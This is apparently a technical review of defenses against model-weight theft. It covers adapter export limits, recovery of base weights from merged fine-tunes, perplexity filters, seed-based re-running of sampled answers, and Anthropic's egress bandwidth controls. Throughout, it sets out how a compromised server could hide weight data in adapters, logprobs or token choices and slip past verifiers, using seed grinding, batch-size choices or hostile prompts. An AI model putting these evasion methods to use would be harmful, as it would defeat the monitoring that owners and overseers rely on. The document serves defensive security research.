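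Two options in Thinking Machines' *SamplingClient* also affect the count. Customers can name the tokens whose logprobs they want at each position in a prompt, up to a limit the server sets. They could assemble the full logit vectors that reveal a model's last layer by naming different tokens in successive requests. Customers can also request random alternatives to each prompt token, and the server returns these alternatives as 64-bit integers. A token needs only 17.6 bits, but a compromised server could send data in all 64 unless a gateway rejects numbers outside the vocabulary.

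Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes three kinds of saved model file, for resuming training, for sampling, and for use outside Tinker. The customer receives only an address on Tinker's servers for the first two, and a temporary download link for each file of the third kind. Thinking Machines also provides a command that uploads an adapter to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so an export limit has to cover these uploads as well as the download links.

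### How large an adapter is

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Take a weight matrix W that turns d_in input numbers into d_out output numbers. Instead of changing W, training produces two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

W + BA

B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The number r is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the change can have. The adapter therefore contains

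r × d_out + r × d_in = r(d_in + d_out) numbers

The introductory example in Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* sets the adapter rank to 32. At that rank, an adapter for an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix contains 32 × 16,384 = 524,288 numbers. The matrix itself contains 67,108,864, or 128 times as many, so 128 exported adapters have the same capacity as the whole matrix at equal precision. At 16 bits per number, one exported adapter holds about 8.4 million bits, as much as 480,000 sampled tokens.

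An adapter of rank r for a square matrix of width d is 2r/d times the size of the matrix, so its relative size grows with the rank and is larger for narrower models. At rank 4,096, the adapter in this example would be as large as the matrix.

A full adapter usually changes many matrices. If one changed every matrix in the trillion-parameter model at the same ratio of 1 to 128, it would have about 7.8 billion numbers and take up 15.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The model's own weights use only 8 bits each, so each adapter number could hold two of them, and 64 exports could carry the model rather than 128. Real adapters are often much smaller. A rank-64 adapter for the four attention matrices in each layer of Mistral-7B has about 55 million numbers and takes up 109 megabytes. Carrying the trillion-parameter model would take about 9,200 files of that size.

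### What a genuine adapter reveals about the model

If the server is honest, an adapter reveals far less about the base weights than its capacity allows. Training starts with B at zero and then adjusts A and B using gradients, which depend on both the customer's examples and the base weights. The adapter file therefore contains some information about the base weights, but not W itself. By the counting argument, at least 128 rank-32 adapters are needed to determine an arbitrary 8,192-by-8,192 matrix at equal precision, even if every bit in them were informative. The real number is probably much higher, because an adapter mostly reflects the customer's examples.

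The file's structure reveals more. If A has 8,192 columns, the matrix it modifies has 8,192 inputs, which is usually the model's width. The list of modified layers can reveal its depth. Carlini and colleagues had to query gpt-3.5-turbo to find its width, but a customer could read the same fact from an adapter file in seconds. Redwood Research lists hiding the architecture as an advantage of a training interface, though it is unsure how much that secrecy is worth. Exporting adapters removes much of that secrecy.

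### What a compromised server can put in the file

A compromised server can skip the training and fill the adapter with pieces of the protected weights. The file would be useless as an adapter, but that does not matter if the customer is the attacker's accomplice. A gateway that checks only the format would accept the file, because it would contain the expected number of matrices, each of the right size and filled with ordinary-looking numbers.

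Testing whether the adapter works would reduce this capacity but not eliminate it. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the last two bits of a number alters it by at most about 2 percent. If the adapter still worked well after that change, the server could use those bits, which make up an eighth of the file. The trillion-parameter model would then need 512 exports instead of 64.

Part of the file has no effect on the model's behavior. Multiplying B by any invertible r-by-r matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product BA unchanged. At rank 32, a server could therefore choose 1,024 numbers per weight matrix freely, or about 16,000 bits, and no test of the adapter's behavior could detect the choice. These bits are only 0.2 percent of the file, and a gateway can eliminate them by multiplying the two factors together and splitting the product again in a fixed way.

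Encryption can interfere with such checks. Tinker lets a customer name up to ten recipients and encrypts the exported files so that only those recipients can read them. This protects the customer's adapter from anyone who intercepts it, but a check can't distinguish an encrypted adapter from encrypted model weights. An owner who wants both protections has to inspect the file before encrypting it at the gateway. A limit on file size works whether or not the file is encrypted.

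### When the adapter is the secret

Many companies run a public model with a private adapter trained on their own data. The base weights then need no protection, but anyone who steals the adapter can reproduce the customized model. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates how long that theft would take if the system could send out at most 1 gigabyte a day. A 100-megabyte adapter would take 2.4 hours, compared with 1,000 days for a 1-terabyte model.

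The post bases its daily figure on the habits of about 20 of its author's colleagues in AI safety. It estimates that their requests and AI agents together produced about 5 gigabytes of output a week, or 0.7 gigabytes a day, from about 20 times as much input. At that output rate, a typical adapter, which the post puts at 10 to 200 megabytes, would take between about 20 minutes and 7 hours to steal.

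According to the post, compressing the company's ordinary output with a general language model and lowering the cap to match would extend the 2.4 hours to about half a day. A compressor adapted to the topic would extend them to about a day, rewriting the answers more briefly to two days, and the unreliable question-and-answer protocol to 25 days if it worked every time. If the thief could store each number in 4 bits instead of 16 and keep a useful copy, the original 2.4 hours would fall to 36 minutes.

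A daily cap can therefore help a security team notice the theft of a private adapter, but the team will have little time to respond. The adapter needs the same protections as a password file or source code, such as strict limits on which machines and people can read it. An adapter for a protected base model is less exposed, because a thief also needs the base model to use it.

### Merged weights

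A service can also deliver a customized model as one set of ordinary weights by adding the adapter to the base. Thinking Machines gives the formula as

W_merged = W + (α / r) BA

where α is a fixed scaling factor. Tinker's instructions have customers do this themselves, using a base model they download from Hugging Face, so the merged weights never have to cross Tinker's boundary. If the base is secret, exporting merged weights is much worse than exporting an adapter. The file contains every number in the matrix rather than 1/128 as many, and the customer receives a complete working model without attacking anything.

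A customer who has both the merged file and its adapter can also recover the original base weights by subtracting the adapter. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that several merged files are enough without the adapters. They were mainly concerned with companies that publish a model only after safety training, since recovering the earlier weights undoes that training.

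Suppose a provider trains several versions of one model. Their matrices are

W₁ = W + M₁, W₂ = W + M₂, W₃ = W + M₃, and so on

where each M is a low-rank change. One merged matrix does not show which part came from the base and which from the training. But subtracting W₂ from W₁ cancels the base and leaves M₁ − M₂, whose rank is at most twice that of one adapter. All the files therefore share one large matrix and differ from it in only a few directions. Each new file narrows down which shared matrix could explain them all.

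Horwitz and colleagues tested three base models, including Mistral-7B with two kinds of training. For each error in the table, they took the base-10 logarithm of each layer's mean squared error and averaged the results across layers, so lower numbers are better. An error of −16 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.00000001 per weight.

| Base model | Adapter rank | Merged models used | Error of one fine-tuned model | Error after recovery |
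|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 16 | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 32 | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on example conversations | 64 | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, trained further on preference data | 64 | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

The attack on Stable Diffusion used adapters from a public website rather than ones trained for the purpose. On a standard measure of visual difference, images from the recovered model scored 0.009 against the original's, compared with 0.514 for images from the fine-tuned models. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. The method needed no training data and did not have to run the model.

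A low numerical error did not always mean that the recovered model behaved like the original. The preference-trained version of Mistral-7B had the lowest error in the table, but its text matched the original's only once the researchers used eight fine-tuned models. Higher ranks made recovery harder. With five merged versions of the image classifier, the error rose from −15.6 at rank 8 to −4.8 at rank 32, where the method had essentially failed. Limiting the rank therefore makes exported adapter files smaller but exported merged models easier to undo.

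### Hiding part of the base

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defense in 2024. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues proposed one in *LoREnc* (2026) for models that run on customers' phones rather than on the owner's server. The owner moves the few strongest components of each base matrix into the authorized adapters, then keeps part of each adapter as a key in secure hardware. The adapter and key together restore the customized model exactly, while the base alone produces nonsense.

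The researchers tested the defense on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against Horwitz and colleagues' recovery method. The error in the recovered base stayed high even as the attacker collected more adapters. Two simpler versions, which used random keys or keys taken from the adapter alone, failed the same test. The defense added less than 1 percent to the model's size, computation and running time.

The protection was less effective against an attacker who retrained the damaged base. On a measure of how well images match their descriptions, the original model scored 0.267 and the damaged base 0.118. Retraining on 100,000 examples raised the damaged base's score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Ahn and colleagues claim practical resistance to known attacks, not a formal guarantee, and assume that the attacker cannot get the keys.

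The method also makes output limits less effective at preventing theft. Removing four components from an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix takes out a part that can be stored as 65,536 numbers, 1/1,024 as many as in the full matrix. Once the rest is on customers' phones, the owner has to protect that small part, which a thief can copy out much faster than the full weights.

### Limits on exports and their cost to research

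The owner of protected weights should not export merged models at all. The owner can be more flexible about exporting adapters, because there are several ways to limit those files.

| Limit | Effect on capacity | Research it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rank | falls in proportion to the rank | training that changes a model extensively |
| Lower precision | halves from 16 bits to 8 | work on small numerical differences |
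| Fewer exports per day | falls in proportion to the number | comparing many versions outside the service |
| Total bytes per day | fixed, whatever the files contain | projects with large adapters or sudden deadlines |
| Review before release | depends on what the reviewer can detect | work that needs fast or confidential exports |
| Adapters stay on the server | no capacity from files | studying, combining or running adapters elsewhere |

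The effects of the first three limits multiply. If 1,000 researchers each export a 100-megabyte adapter every day, they receive 100 gigabytes a day in total, so a compromised server could send out a 1-terabyte model in 10 days. Halving the rank extends that to 20 days, and using 8 bits per number instead of 16 extends it to 40. If each researcher can also export only once a week, the theft takes 280 days.

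A shared limit of about 3.6 gigabytes a day would give nearly the same protection and leave researchers free to choose between a few large adapters and many small ones. It would also be easier to enforce, since the gateway would only have to count bytes, without checking each file's rank or format. However, one team could use up the whole allowance, so the owner would need some way to divide it.

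A rank limit does little to hinder many projects. Redwood Research mentions a Thinking Machines post arguing that LoRA works as well as training the full model for many common purposes. Researchers who want to study the exceptions need higher ranks or full training. The same kind of interface could support full training, but each exported result would then be a complete model. The owner could instead allow high ranks on the server and export only a lower-rank approximation, which may lose some of what the adapter learned.

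Limiting the number of exports mainly affects researchers who study how a model changes during training, since they may save a version every few steps. They can test those versions on the server and download only the ones they need. This replaces large files with sampled text and logprobs, which are usually smaller but still count toward the output budget.

Human reviewers cannot judge an adapter by reading its numbers, so review has to rely on tests. The most thorough check would be to repeat the training on a trusted machine, using the logged examples and commands. Small differences in arithmetic could prevent the two adapters from matching exactly, so the owner should release the trusted machine's copy rather than the original. A compromised training server could then put data in the exported file only if it could also influence the logged commands. The drawbacks are that training takes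 about twice as much compute and the trusted machine needs its own access to the weights.

Keeping adapters on the server gives the strongest protection and still allows a good deal of research. Researchers can train an adapter and sample from it without having the file, as early users of Inkling 2 Small could. They can't inspect its weights, combine it with another adapter using their own software, or run it after the provider shuts down the service. Outside researchers checking a published result also have to rely on the provider to keep the base model available.

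Some work needs direct access to the base weights, so no export policy for adapters would help. Redwood Research names interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as the main example, and thinks research on quantization may also need this access. It expects people who work on pretraining or on making models run faster to manage with small models or early versions that need less protection. A training interface may also use computing power less efficiently, because the customer's program and the server must exchange messages at every step, though the server can recover some of that efficiency by processing several customers' adapters together. Even if a tenth of researchers still needed direct access to the weights, Redwood Research would consider the change a large improvement, because a security team could watch that smaller group more closely.

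## Checking sampled text for hidden data, 2025 to 2026

An owner can keep adapters on the server and stop returning logits, but a chatbot still has to send text. A worst-case budget counts every token at its full 17.6 bits. If the owner can recognize tokens that an honest server would not have sent, the budget can be reduced to count only the choices that would pass inspection.

### Perplexity filters

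Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed running a small language model over everything that leaves the data center and flagging text whose perplexity is too high. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the text, and equals 2^H if the model would need an average of H bits to encode each token. Weights written out as arbitrary tokens would have far higher perplexity than ordinary answers.

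The owner can tolerate many false alarms from the filter. Karvonen calculated that if the owner let out 100 megabytes of flagged text each day, a thief would need 20,000 days to move a 2-terabyte model through that text. But the figure excludes text that passes the filter, which a thief can also use.

Suppose the filter accepts answers of ℓ tokens with an average surprise of at most H bits per token. The small model gives each such answer a probability of at least 2^(−ℓH). Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓH) answers can pass, and the server can hide at most H bits per token. Ordinary chatbot text averaged about 1.35 bits per token under Mistral-7B with an adapter for the right topic. A filter set at that level would reduce the capacity of the text about 13-fold. The owner would have to set it higher, because many answers with no hidden data are more surprising than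 average.

A commenter on the proposal objected that an attacker who controls sampling can fill all of this remaining space with data. The commenter thought compressing the text with the same small model was strictly better, since hardware can then enforce a limit on the bits. Another reply pointed out that an owner can do both, and that the filter is most useful when the attacker controls only some of the machines.

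Rinberg and colleagues' paper on verifying inference cites a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn. The theorem shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a sender can hide a message from any efficient test that examines only the finished text. The message can be almost as long as the randomness in honest text allows, and the test will flag text containing it barely more often than honest text. To lower the limit much further, the owner has to remove the randomness.

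### Re-running answers with the same seed

The seed, which the two data centers in Greenblatt's compression scheme shared, determines every random choice in an answer. One common sampling method draws a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent, the second token occupies the range from 0.67 to 0.91, so a draw of 0.80 selects it. All three tokens are plausible to a checker who lacks the seed, but a checker who has it can tell that only the second is correct.

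Rinberg and colleagues built a monitoring system on this fact, which they published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. It works in three steps:

1. The server that handles customers' requests logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and code.
2. An isolated verification server, which has a trusted copy of the model, re-runs a random sample of the logged answers.
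3. A security team investigates any large discrepancies.

The verification server checks each logged answer by feeding the prompt and the answer through the model together. This single pass gives the probabilities at every position, assuming the logged tokens before it. The server then applies the seed at each position and checks which token it selects. Because the pass handles all the tokens in parallel, it is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating the answer. Generating the answer again would also make the comparison less useful. If the logged answer began "the cat sat beside" and the new one began "the cat sat on", the two would diverge from there, and comparing the rest would be pointless.

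The sample can be small. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. A service that sends 1 terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages a day. The owner would have to check about 108,000 of them, or 0.02 percent, to have the same 99 percent chance of collecting at least 1,000 that contain hidden data.

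### Rounding noise

An honest server's answer does not always match its re-run exactly. If it did, a server could not change a single token without risking detection. The mismatches arise because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is handling at once, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times.

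These differences rarely change a token. A draw of 0.80 is far from the boundaries at 0.67 and 0.91, so small shifts in the probabilities would not change the token. A draw very close to 0.67 could select either the first token or the second. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found that over 98 percent of tokens matched when the provider and the verifier used the same seed. Where tokens differed, there were typically only two or three alternatives.

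Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found mismatches on 0.40 to 1.75 percent of tokens in four open models. Even at these low rates, between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so an owner who treated every mismatch as an attack would wrongly flag all of those answers.

The noise also depends on where the model runs. Rinberg and colleagues sent GPT-4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and arranged the answers in a tree that branched wherever two answers diverged. About 5 percent of the points in the tree had more than one continuation. When they repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the figure was 0.2 percent.

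### The set of acceptable tokens

The verifier has to decide which mismatches rounding could plausibly explain. Rinberg and colleagues define the fixed-seed sampling likelihood of a token i as

FSSL(i) = Pr[the seed selects token i]

where the probability is taken over the small variations that honest rounding causes. A token that the seed selects by a wide margin has a likelihood near 1, and almost all others have a likelihood near 0. When two tokens are nearly tied, both can have a substantial likelihood.

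The researchers estimate this likelihood by treating the rounding differences as small random noise in the logits. Their experiments used vLLM, which samples by the Gumbel-max method, adding a random number to each logit and picking the token with the largest total. Since the verifier can regenerate the random numbers from the seed, it can estimate how likely rounding was to give the logged token the largest total.

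The acceptable tokens at position t are those whose likelihood reaches a threshold τ:

A_t = {i : FSSL_t(i) ≥ τ}

A server that wants to pass inspection has to choose from this set, so it can hide at most log₂ |A_t| bits at that position. Over a whole answer,

hidden data ≤ Σ log₂ |A_t|, summed over all positions t

A position with one acceptable token can hide no data, because log₂ 1 = 0. If a 500-token answer has 490 such positions and 10 with two acceptable tokens, it can hide at most 10 bits. A budget without verification counts the same answer as 8,800 bits.

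The check has to include the sampling step. Some verification systems compare only fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a dishonest provider could pass such a check by writing any text it wanted, running the model over it, and submitting the correct fingerprints. These would show that the model had processed the text, but not that it had written it.

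### Three theorems

Rinberg and colleagues prove limits on an attacker who tries to send a random string of n bits in an answer of ℓ tokens. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the compromised server and its accomplice outside both know the seed. The verifier accepts an answer if its average surprise, given the seed, is at most r bits per token. By the same counting argument as for the perplexity filter, no more than 2^(ℓr) answers can pass, and

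probability of success − 2^(−n) ≤ (2^(ℓr) − 1) / 2ⁿ

The attacker can therefore send at most r bits per token. This limit can be much lower than a perplexity filter's because someone with the seed can predict most tokens. The theorem also bounds the false alarm rate, but that bound is useless whenever r is below a token's full capacity, because it exceeds 1. An owner has to measure the rate instead.

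Theorem 5.3 assumes that the accomplice does not know the seed. It also simplifies the noise. Each position independently has q acceptable tokens with probability p, and only one otherwise. The limit is then

(p + δ) log₂ q bits per token

where δ is a small safety margin, and the attacker has an additional chance of success that shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Based on their experiments, the researchers suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, which gives about 0.02 bits per token. At that rate, the trillion-parameter model would take 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens. The imaginary service with 10 billion tokens a day would need about 110 years to send them, compared with 45 days at full capacity.

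The margin δ is needed because some answers offer more choices than others. A 500-token answer would have 10 open positions on average, but about one in 300 such answers would have at least 20. A server that could try hundreds of answers could pick one of those. The theorem therefore requires the random number for each position to depend on the tokens before it, and limits how many possibilities the server can explore. An owner could enforce that limit by requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed. The seed must also be too long to send within the answer.

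Theorem 5.2 covers a stricter design in which a trusted machine releases the randomness for the next token only after the server has committed to the current one. Rinberg and colleagues call the result very strong and describe Theorem 5.3 as slightly weaker. However, the formula printed in Theorem 5.2 is

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1)

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). With p = 0.02 and q = 2, this comes to 0.86 bits per token, which is 43 times looser than Theorem 5.3.

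The formula appears to contain an error. It treats the 98 percent of tokens that the server cannot control as if each one delivered the wrong symbol. But a two-symbol channel that is wrong 98 percent of the time is almost perfect, because the receiver can reverse every symbol. Tokens outside the server's control should be right half the time by chance, which makes the error rate 49 percent. The formula then gives about 0.0003 bits per token, which fits the researchers' description. An owner should not use the printed formula as the tighter bound.

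### How much room the noise leaves

To measure the remaining capacity, Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated answers of up to 500 tokens using four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They calculated the most data any attacker could hide in tokens that the verifier would accept, rather than simulating an attack.

Their likelihood estimates were not perfectly calibrated. In the experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, about 0.1 percent of honest tokens received the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second test based on the token's rank in the model's raw logits.

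| Class | Likelihood given the seed | Rank by raw logit | Bits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | at or above the threshold | any | log₂ of the number of acceptable tokens |
| Suspicious | below the threshold | within the top R | log₂ R |
| Dangerous | below the threshold | outside the top R | full capacity of a token |

With R = 8, a suspicious token counts for 3 bits instead of about 17. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this system left less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity for hidden data, or under 0.09 bits per token, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. If a company sent 1 terabyte of text a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse.

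The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate for this result below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but its list of contributions puts the rate at 10⁻² percent, or 0.01 percent. The charts show false positives in percent, so the abstract probably dropped the percent sign. At 1 percent, 500-token answers would contain an average of five false alarms each, while at 0.01 percent they would contain an average of one in every 20 answers.

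These measurements used ordinary prompts, but the attacker's accomplice can choose the prompts. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, tested six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using prompts designed to make the answers less predictable. When many tokens have similar probabilities, near ties are more common and the verifier has to accept more alternatives. The slowdown was 146-fold to 254-fold on ordinary prompts but only 60-fold to 118-fold on the most effective hostile ones. Even on ordinary prompts, the slowdown for Qwen3-30B was 146-fold, below the 200-fold that Rinberg and colleagues reported for that model.

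The table converts these rates into the time needed to steal the trillion-parameter model from the service with 10 billion tokens a day.

| Check on the text | Bits hidden per token | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 45 days |
| Perplexity filter at 1.35 bits | 1.35 | 1.6 years |
| Verification, ordinary prompts (Kezins) | 0.067 to 0.119 | 18 to 33 years |
| Verification, hostile prompts (Kezins) | 0.145 to 0.286 | 8 to 15 years |
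| Theorem 5.3, two tokens at 2% of positions | 0.02 | 110 years |

A thief who first shrank the weights 7-fold would cut all of these times to a seventh, so the worst case for verification would be about 13 months. Ten times as much traffic would cut that to about six weeks.

Kezins recommends adjusting the verifier's tolerance to each token's unpredictability instead of using a fixed threshold. Another option is to limit the accounts that receive the most room for hidden data. The verifier already calculates the acceptable set for each answer it checks, so it could add up log₂ |A_t| for each account and slow down any account with an unusually high total. This would also slow down some innocent customers, such as those who ask for random passwords.

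### Distinguishing a slow leak from noise

If a service checked all 10 billion of its daily tokens, even a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would wrongly flag a million of them. Rinberg and colleagues leave the owner to decide how to combine the evidence, because an attacker could hide data in one customer's answers or spread it across thousands of customers' answers.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the simplest policy, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. On every model, at least 98 percent of simulated runs had a false alarm within 250 honest answers. The policy also missed one of the simulated attacks entirely, because the altered tokens counted only as suspicious.

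Their alternative keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contained a particular kind of mismatch and 0 otherwise. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The monitor sets λ from earlier answers, and a larger λ makes the score more sensitive.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 20/9. A mismatch then triples the score, and an answer without one reduces it to seven-ninths. For an honest server, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Because it starts at 1, it has at most a 0.5 percent chance of reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. If mismatches appeared in 30 percent of answers, the score would typically pass 200 after about 35 answers. The real monitor averages seven such scores for different sizes of mismatch. Mistakes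 in estimating q add at most another 0.5 percent, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

The monitor raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated runs for each model. It caught attackers who did not know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch, and the results depended on how noisy the model was. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had three times as many honest mismatches, a leak of 0.03 bits per token went undetected.

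Both simulated attacks required the accomplice to receive logprobs with the text. Anthropic's interface does not return them, and Google is phasing them out for its Gemini 3 models. Removing logprobs would defeat these attacks, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that an attacker could still send data more slowly through the text alone.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software match those used for calibration. The owner has to collect the calibration answers when the server is known to be honest, and repeat the process after any significant change.

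### Removing the noise

Reproducible rounding would make verification simpler. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that rounding is usually reproducible. Two ordinary programs for running models gave bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware model, software versions, number format, division of work among processors, and batch size (the number of requests the processor handles together) stayed the same. The exceptions were some routines for compressed weights that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

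Of these conditions, only the batch size changes constantly, so a provider could make its answers reproducible by logging one extra integer for each pass through the model. The verifier could then demand an exact match, which would leave only one acceptable token at each position and no room for hidden data in the text. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia processor on an ordinary CPU, so the verifier would not necessarily need the provider's hardware.

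A compromised server might still be able to hide some data if it controls how requests are grouped. Batch size affects rounding, so when two tokens are nearly tied, the server could choose the size that produces the token it needs and then log that size truthfully. To prevent this, the owner could have a trusted machine set the batch sizes or use software whose results do not depend on them. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines' implementation of such software reduced token throughput by about 20 percent, while DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the version in its V4 models.

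Rinberg and colleagues suggest a less demanding change, in which the server would choose between nearly tied tokens by a fixed rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. There would then be less reason for the verifier to accept the other nearly tied tokens.

### What verification assumes

All of these limits hold only if the verifier has not been compromised. An intruder who has taken over the inference servers may also try to take over the verification server, which holds another copy of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having a separate team manage it, running it on code that predates the intrusion, or keeping it almost entirely disconnected from other systems. The verification server needs to report little more than whether each answer passed, so the owner can give it a far stricter upload limit than the inference servers.

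The logs have to match what customers received, but a compromised server could log a legitimate answer and send a different one. Cryptographic records can reveal later changes to a log but cannot correct an entry that was false from the start, so a machine outside the server's control has to do the logging. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the connection between the data center and the outside world, which would also capture messages that bypassed the usual gateway.

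The server must also be unable to predict which answers the verifier will check, or it could hide data in the others. The limit on hidden data applies only to attackers who want to avoid detection. A server that ignored the check could send data at full capacity until someone stopped it. At the imaginary service, a one-day delay in stopping it would leak about 2 percent of the trillion-parameter model, which may be tolerable. To block hidden data entirely, the owner would have to check every answer before releasing it. If checking is 3 to 10 times faster than writing, this would add roughly 10 to 33 percent to the computing needed for the answers, and each prompt would also have to be processed again.

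Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about who may choose the seed. Their threat model lets an outside attacker control it, but an appendix assumes that no attacker can choose or influence it. The appendix's assumption is safer, because a server that could try 1,000 seeds and pick among the resulting answers could hide about 10 bits in each answer, and every token would pass verification. Each extra bit per answer would double the work, so this is a slow way to steal a large model, but 26 answers could carry a 256-bit key. An owner can prevent this by having the gateway assign the seeds and by limiting retries.

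Verification does not cover timing or other side channels. It also would not catch a model trained to output part of its own weights, because the trusted copy would output the same part and the answers would match. A cap on total output would still limit such a leak.

Some features of real services also need separate treatment. Many providers speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model decides which to keep. Some versions keep any proposal that is likely enough, which gives the server more acceptable tokens to choose from. Logprobs would need their own tolerance for rounding. If noise affected the last four bits of each number, a server could hide 4 bits in each one, 200 times the per-token limit in Theorem 5.3.

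Verification can help a company even if nobody tries to steal its weights. Karvonen and colleagues used it to detect, almost perfectly and from only 300 tokens, models whose weights had been reduced to 4 bits. They also mention a bug in Anthropic's service that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. A company that already re-runs answers to find such bugs would need to add relatively little to look for hidden data.

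### Checking agreements about computing

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) applies the same idea to agreements that restrict how a country or company uses its AI computers. Here the suspect is the owner of the computers, and the hidden data would be the results of forbidden work. Petrie and Mühlhäuser presented the design at a technical AI governance workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML.

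All traffic to and from the computers would pass through a device that the inspector controls. The device would keep cryptographic records of the encrypted traffic without reading it. Occasionally, the inspector would pick an output at random and ask the owner to show that a permitted computation, run on the recorded inputs, predicts it well. Under the formula used in arithmetic coding, a token predicted with 99 percent probability leaves about 0.014 bits unexplained, and one predicted with 50 percent probability leaves one bit. If nearly all the output is predictable, it has little room for the results of undeclared work.

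The owner may not want to show the inspector its model or its customers' data. Petrie and Mühlhäuser propose three solutions. The owner could repeat the computation inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, or the inspector could repeat it inside an enclosure that the owner controls. The owner could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. These proofs are still very slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation.

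Petrie and Mühlhäuser plan a prototype but report no experimental results. Kezins argues that the design has the same weakness to hostile prompts as Rinberg and colleagues' system, because less predictable answers leave more of the output unexplained. The problem could be harder to control here because the inspected party may also choose the prompts its computers receive.

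## One budget for the interface and its hosts, 2025 to 2026

Upload caps and checks on sampled text began as proposals, but companies have started to build them. Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These controls limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights.

### Anthropic's egress controls

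Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the limits among more than 100 new security measures. Many of the others follow common practice, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights. The company considered the egress limits more unusual and experimental, and it gave three reasons for them:

- To set the limits, staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and how. This had already helped them detect and respond to attacks.
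- Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would struggle to finish before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network.
- The limits help the company prepare for a possible move to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world.

Anthropic said in its announcement that its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, so the control both limits bandwidth and detects possible thefts. Outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take because neither document gives the size of the limits.

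Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminals, activists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not state hackers who target the company specifically or employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. It also planned to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Exceptions are especially serious for an egress limit, because one uncapped machine with access to the weights could send out the whole model.

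Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still listed its egress limits among ten weight-security controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so the public cannot tell whether the egress limits have known gaps. The company still excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who exploit newly discovered software flaws, adding that no leading AI developer could yet stop them.

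Anthropic has also been testing stricter isolation. Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of air-gapped workflows, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. The update gives no figures for the lost productivity.

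The company had also built a prototype that checks whether production outputs came from a particular set of weights. The company now cryptographically signs all internal token traffic, and the signatures have caught one harmless error. A signature shows that nobody has changed the tokens since a server signed them, but a compromised server could sign stolen data, which only the check against the weights could catch.

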